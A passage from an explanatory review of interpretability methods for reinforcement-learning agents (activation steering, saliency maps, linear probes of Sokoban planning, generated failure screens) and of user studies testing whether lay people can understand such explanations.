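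The researchers could also weaken the agent's goal of reaching the cheese. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the activations while the agent played. The agent then often behaved as if there were no cheese, but adding the difference did not make it pursue the cheese more strongly. A similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the agent's tendency to go there when added, but did not weaken it when subtracted. These vectors therefore do not simply turn the agent's goals up and down.

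As with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, reward curves could have shown at most that something went wrong in new mazes, not that the agent had two goals. A saliency map would probably have been bright over the cheese in many mazes, which is useful, but the corner is only a location and may contain no object for the map to highlight. A t-SNE map of the whole layer would probably have grouped mazes by layout, because the other 117 channels would have outweighed the 11 cheese channels. A researcher who mapped only those 11 might have seen the cheese's position clearly, but would have had to find them first.

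### Shrinking the memory by 1 per cent

The CoinRun agent has no memory, and saliency methods usually alter only the current screen. Greydanus and colleagues tried to extend their method to agents with memory. Their agents' memory is a list of numbers with no spatial arrangement, so there is no patch to blur. Instead, they reduced every number by 1 per cent at each step and measured how much the policy's output changed. This produces a line over time instead of a map.

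In Pong and Breakout, the line peaked just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders there was no clear pattern. The researchers called the results preliminary and noted that the policy might be more sensitive to any disturbance just before the ball arrives, when a small error loses a point. The peaks therefore don't establish that the agent relies on memory to time its shot. Reducing the signal from the current screen by 1 per cent at the same moments would have been a fair control. If the resulting line peaked in the same place, the original peak would be weak evidence about memory in particular.

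Even with the control, the test would show when the memory matters but not what it contains. The line would look the same whether the agent was storing the ball's speed, its own last move or a count of bounces.

### Reading a plan square by square

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good players think ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent that solves these puzzles had learned to plan, even though its designers gave it no model of the game for simulating future moves.

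The agent's memory has the same layout as the 8 by 8 board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations, on these numbers. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form. For each square, the probes predicted either the direction from which the agent would next step onto it or the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe has only 160 weights, 32 per answer, which is too few to solve a puzzle by itself.

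The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers gave the agent extra computation by making it wait five steps before moving.

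This could still be a by-product of some other process, so the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar size as the baseline.

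| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied greatly between attempts, so some of the effect may come from just disturbing the short route. But the probe vectors worked much better in every column, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes detect.

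Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps because they thought, following Atrey and colleagues, that the maps can depend on subjective interpretation. They also did not use t-SNE maps, and they grouped Zahavy's work with methods that explain agents through examples and do not study the network's internals. That grouping seems unfair because Zahavy's maps were made from the network's activations, though Zahavy and colleagues never edited those activations.

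A saliency map could mark a box, a target or a wall on the current board, but not the planned moves, because they are not on the board yet. A t-SNE map could show that the agent treats two positions alike, but not which route it intends to take from either. The reward curve would show that the agent solves hard puzzles, which suggests planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might score just as well.

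There is now direct evidence that reward curves can miss differences in how quickly agents plan. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents with two and four layers on about the same computing budget per step, and their returns were almost identical. Probes like Bush's showed that the four-layer agent had a more complete plan at the start of an episode, and that the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps. Anokhin and colleagues did not edit the plans, however, so the claim that these agents act on them rests on the earlier work.

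### What probes miss

Probes can also mislead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another Sokoban network of the same design and could read its plan without a probe. In 59 of its 96 memory channels, a high activation on a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also erased 37 channels picked at random from the 59, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

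Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent for probe vectors. For box movement the gap was small, at 86.3 per cent against 82.5 per cent. They attribute the difference to the way a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe's accuracy, like a t-SNE cluster, can therefore reflect information that the agent doesn't use to choose its moves.

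The channels also showed that the agent doesn't quite pursue the intended goal. It loses 0.1 points per step in training, so it should prefer short routes, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network extends all the candidate routes at once and keeps whichever connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The reward curve could hardly have shown the difference, because in ordinary puzzles taking the first route to connect leads to nearly the same moves as taking the shortest.

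Probing also requires someone to think of the right thing to probe for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents Bush's research question and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the paper. In the best set-up, the teams rediscovered on average 75.8 per cent of the paper's findings. They did best on the probing results and less well on the interventions, and they missed that the agent plans from both ends. Other systems rediscovered between 6 and 19 per cent, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on and never corrected the mistake. Saliency maps and t-SNE maps can be made without such a guess, which is an advantage when nobody yet knows what to look for.

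### Generating screens that expose a weakness

Saliency maps need an existing screen, as Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) point out in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. t-SNE maps do too, so neither tool can show an agent's worst mistake if it never appears in the recordings. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore generated new screens to meet criteria they chose.

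They trained a generator, a network that turns 100 numbers into a game screen, on 10,000 frames of the agent's play. Then they searched for numbers that produce a screen with some chosen property. To find a hopeless situation, for example, they lowered

T = Σᵢ qᵢ·exp(βqᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βqₖ)

where the q's are the agent's Q-values for the possible actions. T is a smooth version of the highest Q-value, so a low T means that even the best action looks bad to the agent. Searching over the pixels directly doesn't work, because it produces images that excite the network but look nothing like the game.

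An ordinary generator tends to leave out small things like the ball in Pong, so the researchers gave more weight to the pixels with the strongest gradients in the agent's saliency map. To test this, they let the agent play from reconstructed screens. In Pong it scored 14, the same as on real screens, compared with −8 on screens from an ordinary generator. In Q*bert its score still fell from 64 on real screens to 31 on reconstructed ones, so generated screens from that game are less trustworthy.

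In Seaquest, researchers searched for screens on which the agent would most strongly favour each action. For every action, many of these screens showed the oxygen running out, although surfacing is the only sensible response. This suggested that the agent had not learned what low oxygen means. The researchers then watched it play and found that it died mostly from suffocation.

Their most worrying example is a driving agent trained in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. The generated screens it rated worst contained traffic lights, other cars and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit someone. This alone is weak evidence that the agent missed the danger, since a generator trained on careful pedestrians may be unable to draw a careless one. The researchers therefore tested the agent in a version of the simulator where people crossed while looking at their phones,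 and it ran them over. Its training rewards could not have revealed this problem, because nobody in the original simulator stepped out in front of the car.

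## Can people without machine-learning training use these tools?

Nobody appears to have given the same people a reward curve, a t-SNE map and a saliency map of the same agents and compared how well they did with each. The 2018 complaint that non-experts find the older tools hard to interpret has therefore never been tested directly. Researchers have tested saliency maps on lay people several times, t-SNE maps hardly at all and reward curves, it seems, never. User studies are rare in this field. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), of which only 16 included a user study.

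### Spotting the agent that copies

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University about two of their Breakout agents, the one that copied the expert's moves from the hint pixels and the control agent that had to rely on the game itself. The students watched videos of both agents and answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps laid over them and answered again. The table shows what percentage of the students gave each answer when asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

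| | Can't tell | Agent that copies hints | Agent that relies on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain videos | 16.1 | 48.4 | 35.5 |
| Videos with saliency maps | 16.1 | 25.8 | 58.1 |

The number of students who picked the sound agent rose from 11 to 18 after they saw the maps. The two agents play almost identically, so the students' first answers were probably close to guesses, and the maps gave them evidence for choosing between the agents.

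The design allows other explanations, though. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group saw them twice. By the second round the students knew the questions, and they could have taken the coloured overlay, which appeared only then, as a sign that the researchers expected them to change their minds. The percentages also don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the sound agent and none switched away, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2 per cent of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure is about 9 per cent.

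The students also said which visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the agent that copied hints, 67.7 per cent chose the ball without maps, and the same share chose the hint pixels with maps. That is a big shift, but the question mostly tests whether people can see which part of a picture is bright. Drawing the right conclusion is harder, and eight students still thought the copying agent was more robust after seeing its maps.

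### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps, which shade each object by how much it raises or lowers the expected return, on 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh. In the first task, people watched a five-second clip of a Ms. Pac-Man agent twice, then judged whether three frames of a saliency map came from that clip. They averaged 61.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and improved from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. This suggests that people can connect the maps to the game and get better with practice, but that beginners get only a little out of them.

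The second task was to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next turn. Half the participants saw the last three screens before the decision, and the other half saw saliency maps of those screens. The map group got 58.0 per cent right and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

The averages don't show how much the results varied between scenarios. One of the ten had a cherry to the left and pellets below. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to go for the cherry, as a person might. In the map group, 60 per cent correctly predicted that it would keep going down towards the pellets. In another scenario, the screenshot group did better. Iyer and colleagues call three of the ten differences significant, but none would remain significant after the usual correction for making ten comparisons.

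The comparison was also slightly odd because the maps replaced the screenshots, so no group saw both. The map group could not see the walls in those frames or tell clearly what the objects were.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested combining saliency maps with reward bars, which chart the return the agent expects from each action, split by type of reward. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. In the simple strategy game they built, the agent must attack one of four objects at each decision. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them when it or its allies take damage. One group saw only the game and the score. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both.

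At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation. An explanation could therefore help only with later decisions, which makes this a harder test than Iyer's. No group got better at predicting during the session. When the agent chose an enemy of middling strength over the strongest and the weakest, none of the four groups did better than random guessing.

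On three of the decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with none did best. One person without explanations got a decision right by assuming the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

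At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the people who saw no explanation predicted the agent's action correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. The reward bars may have helped when the agent attacked an enemy instead of saving an ally. Only 19 people predicted this, and 68 per cent of them had seen reward bars, but that is too few people to be sure the bars helped.

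A bad saliency map can also be worse than no map. Puri and colleagues gave 40 fairly strong chess players 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map for the chess program's chosen move. The table compares their method, SARFA, with the two older methods.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
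| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues observed that the blur maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They write that the object maps were slightly better than no map, but in their table people solved fewer than half as many puzzles with object maps as with no map, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

In this test, the program's move is the solution to the puzzle, so a map of the pieces behind that move works as a hint. The players knew chess well enough to use the hint without knowing how the program chose the move, so the test did not measure whether they understood the agent.

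Image classifiers should be easier to explain than reinforcement learning agents, since they make one decision about one picture. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps helped people predict how a classifier would label new images, but people who saw the maps were right only 60.7 per cent of the time.

### Describing a strategy

Predicting single moves may be too strict a test, since someone can understand an agent's general approach and still misjudge a close decision. After the 14 decisions, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made its choices, and scored the answers against a list of correct ideas. Participants who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. When the researchers pooled the groups to isolate the effect of each explanation, the reward bars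 had a clear effect (p = 0.012) and the saliency maps had a weaker one that could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

People seem to have learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. So had all eight who noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for hurting its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. The agent had this flaw because its random exploratory moves sometimes hit allies during training. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent played differently when it was about to die, but only 15 people mentioned this, 10 of whom had seen maps. Since about half of all participants had maps, chance alone would produce a split like that about 15 per cent of the time.

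Half of the participants studied engineering, and 97 of the 124 had played strategy games for at least ten hours, so they were not typical members of the public. The researchers had told them that a saliency map is "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This description is easy to grasp, but it encourages people to read the map as a record of what the agent is looking at and thinking about, when the map shows only what the agent's output is sensitive to.

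The choice of which moments of play to show may matter more than the saliency maps. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested this on 133 people recruited online in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one with the normal reward, one that earned points only for power pills, and one with a heavy penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants watched short video summaries of the agents, which showed either typical moments or moments a program had picked because the agent's best and worst actions had very different Q-values. Half of the groups also saw saliency maps laid over the videos.

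Participants chose the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They also judged which of two agents played better. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on this task.

| Summary | Average score for objects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Typical moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
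| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without maps, choosing important moments significantly improved both results. Adding maps did not significantly improve either, although the rise from 54 to 65 per cent came close to significance. The maps also seemed to help people who saw important moments to describe the agents' strategies in their own words, raising the average score from 1.50 to 2.13, but this rise was not significant either. The maps mostly showed that the agents responded to the area around Ms. Pac-Man, while the summaries were better at showing each agent's goal.

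Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. Some complained that the highlighting was hard to follow in a moving video. The students in Greydanus's study also watched videos, but their maps were much easier to follow because the hint pixels stayed in one place.

People also misread the maps. In pilot studies, some thought that an agent with highlights all over the screen must be good because it was considering more information, when its attention was scattered because it had not yet learned what mattered. People who knew about deep learning found the maps easier to interpret. In the main study, 19 participants had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among them, those who saw maps averaged 2.25 to 2.5 correct comparisons out of three, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the important moments without maps. Each group had only four or five of these participants,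 so the result is at most suggestive, but it comes closest to direct evidence that saliency maps suit trained readers better.

### Naming the agent's goal

Users might want to know more about an agent than its next move. Towers and colleagues tested whether people could work out what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned a point for every dot it ate, one for energy pills and the ghosts it could eat after taking them, and one for every step it survived. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

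They recruited 100 people through a crowdsourcing website. Each question showed a game screen and an explanation of the agent's behaviour there, and people had to pick the agent's goal from the four. Every participant answered four questions with each of four explanations, so the researchers collected 400 answers for each explanation:

| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
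|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With 400 answers, a guesser's score typically varies by about 2 percentage points by chance, so people did no better than guessing with the saliency maps and barely better with the description of the next action.

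The forecast did better than chance mainly because of one agent, whose goal was to die. The forecast gave people each agent's expected rewards in words and as a chart, and only this agent had negative rewards. People identified its goal 50.5 per cent of the time, but they were close to guessing for the other three. The videos worked for all four goals, with accuracy ranging from 40.5 per cent for eating dots to 69.3 per cent for hunting pills and ghosts.

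For each of the four agents, the most common answer among people who saw saliency maps was wrong. When the agent was trying to die, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues think people misread the maps in a consistent way because they assume the agent finds the same things important as they would. That is plausible, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time.

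The test was hard for SARFA, which Puri and colleagues designed to explain an agent's next action rather than its long-term goal. A ghost could be bright on the saliency map whether the agent was running away from it or towards it. SARFA gave the best results in the chess study, where the task was to find a single move. To identify an agent's goal, a person needs to see some of its behaviour over time, and the video was the only explanation that showed this.

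Towers and colleagues did not include a group that saw only the screen, or an ordinary recording of the agent at play, so it is unclear how much of the 53 per cent came from the way their method selects videos and how much from simply watching the agent. They also report that several participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the agents sometimes made poor moves for their own goals. If they ran the survey again, they would improve the instructions, add attention checks, which this survey lacked, and ask more questions per explanation.

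Prior knowledge of AI did not predict who did well. This doesn't fit easily with the hint in Huber's study that experts gained more from saliency maps. But if a map contains little information about the goal, expertise won't help anyone find it.

### Feeling sure and being right

People in the Towers study were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38 per cent of those were right. Accuracy across all answers was 35 per cent, so confidence was a very poor guide to whether an answer was right. It was of some use with the videos, where people were right 31.2 per cent of the time when unconfident and 60.3 per cent when very confident. With the description of the next action, people were right in only 20.8 per cent of the 48 answers they felt surest of.

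People's ratings of how well they understood each explanation were misleading too. They rated the description of the next action almost as high as the videos, although they did far worse with it. They rated the forecast of rewards lowest, although it came second in accuracy. People may be rating how easily they can follow the explanation itself. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why the agent would go there.

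Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people were also confident but performed poorly. In one, people had to choose the better of two agents, and in the other they had to identify the rewards that an agent valued most. The pattern also appears outside reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations made people trust an AI system more without making their final decisions more accurate.

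Researchers still use ratings as evidence that an explanation works. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains agents with small diagrams of causes and effects, and judges explainability by whether participants agreed that the diagrams were helpful, satisfying and sufficient. The average ratings ranged from 4.38 to 4.63, and the paper concludes that people found the explanations "highly effective". The explanations may have been effective, but participants in the Towers study also thought they understood explanations when they were still guessing.

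*ReShap* (2026) also measures accuracy, along with response times and trust. Its 50 participants see screens from Ms. Pac-Man with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that imitates an agent, and have to work out which action the tree chooses. But people can do well on this task just by following the rules correctly. The study tests only this one explanation, so it can't show whether a decision tree is easier to use than a saliency map.

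Gyevnar and Towers suggest judging an explanation by whether it changes what people do, which they call actionability. They would still use ratings to find out what people like. An explanation won't help people who dislike it too much to read it, even if reading it would make them more accurate.

### Reading scatter plots and score curves

The evidence on t-SNE maps comes from people reading maps of data other than reinforcement-learning agents. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) calls user studies of such maps relatively rare. In these studies, people tended to ignore what the methods are designed to preserve and used them as black boxes. Novices preferred maps with smooth, gradual structures, while experts adapted their preference to the data. People also preferred maps that "catch the eye", and clearly separated groups make a map more eye-catching.

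t-SNE can draw clean clusters from data that is only very faintly clustered, so the maps that people like best may be the ones most likely to mislead them. But most of these findings are about which maps people prefer, not how often a lay reader would draw a false conclusion from a map of an agent's activations.

Researchers who planned to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers across the United States published a map made with UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, and coloured it by self-reported race. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), the map drew criticism because its seemingly well-defined clusters were an artefact of UMAP, and the map did not show how uncertain those clusters were. The paper proposes making many maps and showing readers how much they vary. This could stop people reading too much into one map, but it also gives beginners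 more to take in.

Professionals misread maps too, as Cashman and colleagues found in published research. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues say that understanding why a pattern appears on a t-SNE map may be daunting, especially for non-experts. Their user study tested the interactive tool they had built to help analysts, not how well lay people read a plain map.

If trained researchers make these mistakes, lay people probably will too, and they would also have to learn what an activation is before they could say anything about the agent. So the 2018 complaint about t-SNE is probably right, but it is still a guess, because nobody has tested lay people on the relevant questions.

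There is even less evidence on how well people without machine-learning training understand reward curves. Line charts are familiar from school and the news, so most people could probably tell from two curves which agent ended with the higher score. It is less clear whether they would understand that each line averages several training runs, or what the shaded band around it means.

The closest thing to a test of reward curves is the reward forecast in the Towers study. The forecast shows the rewards predicted for one agent over the next 40 steps, whereas a reward curve shows the rewards agents received throughout training, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other. Participants could apparently use the forecast's simplest feature, whether the rewards were positive or negative, but they mostly failed when they had to work out a goal from the size and frequency of the rewards.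 They also found the forecast the hardest of the four explanations, perhaps because it requires some idea of what a reward is and how an agent learns to collect more of it. Reward curves require the same knowledge.
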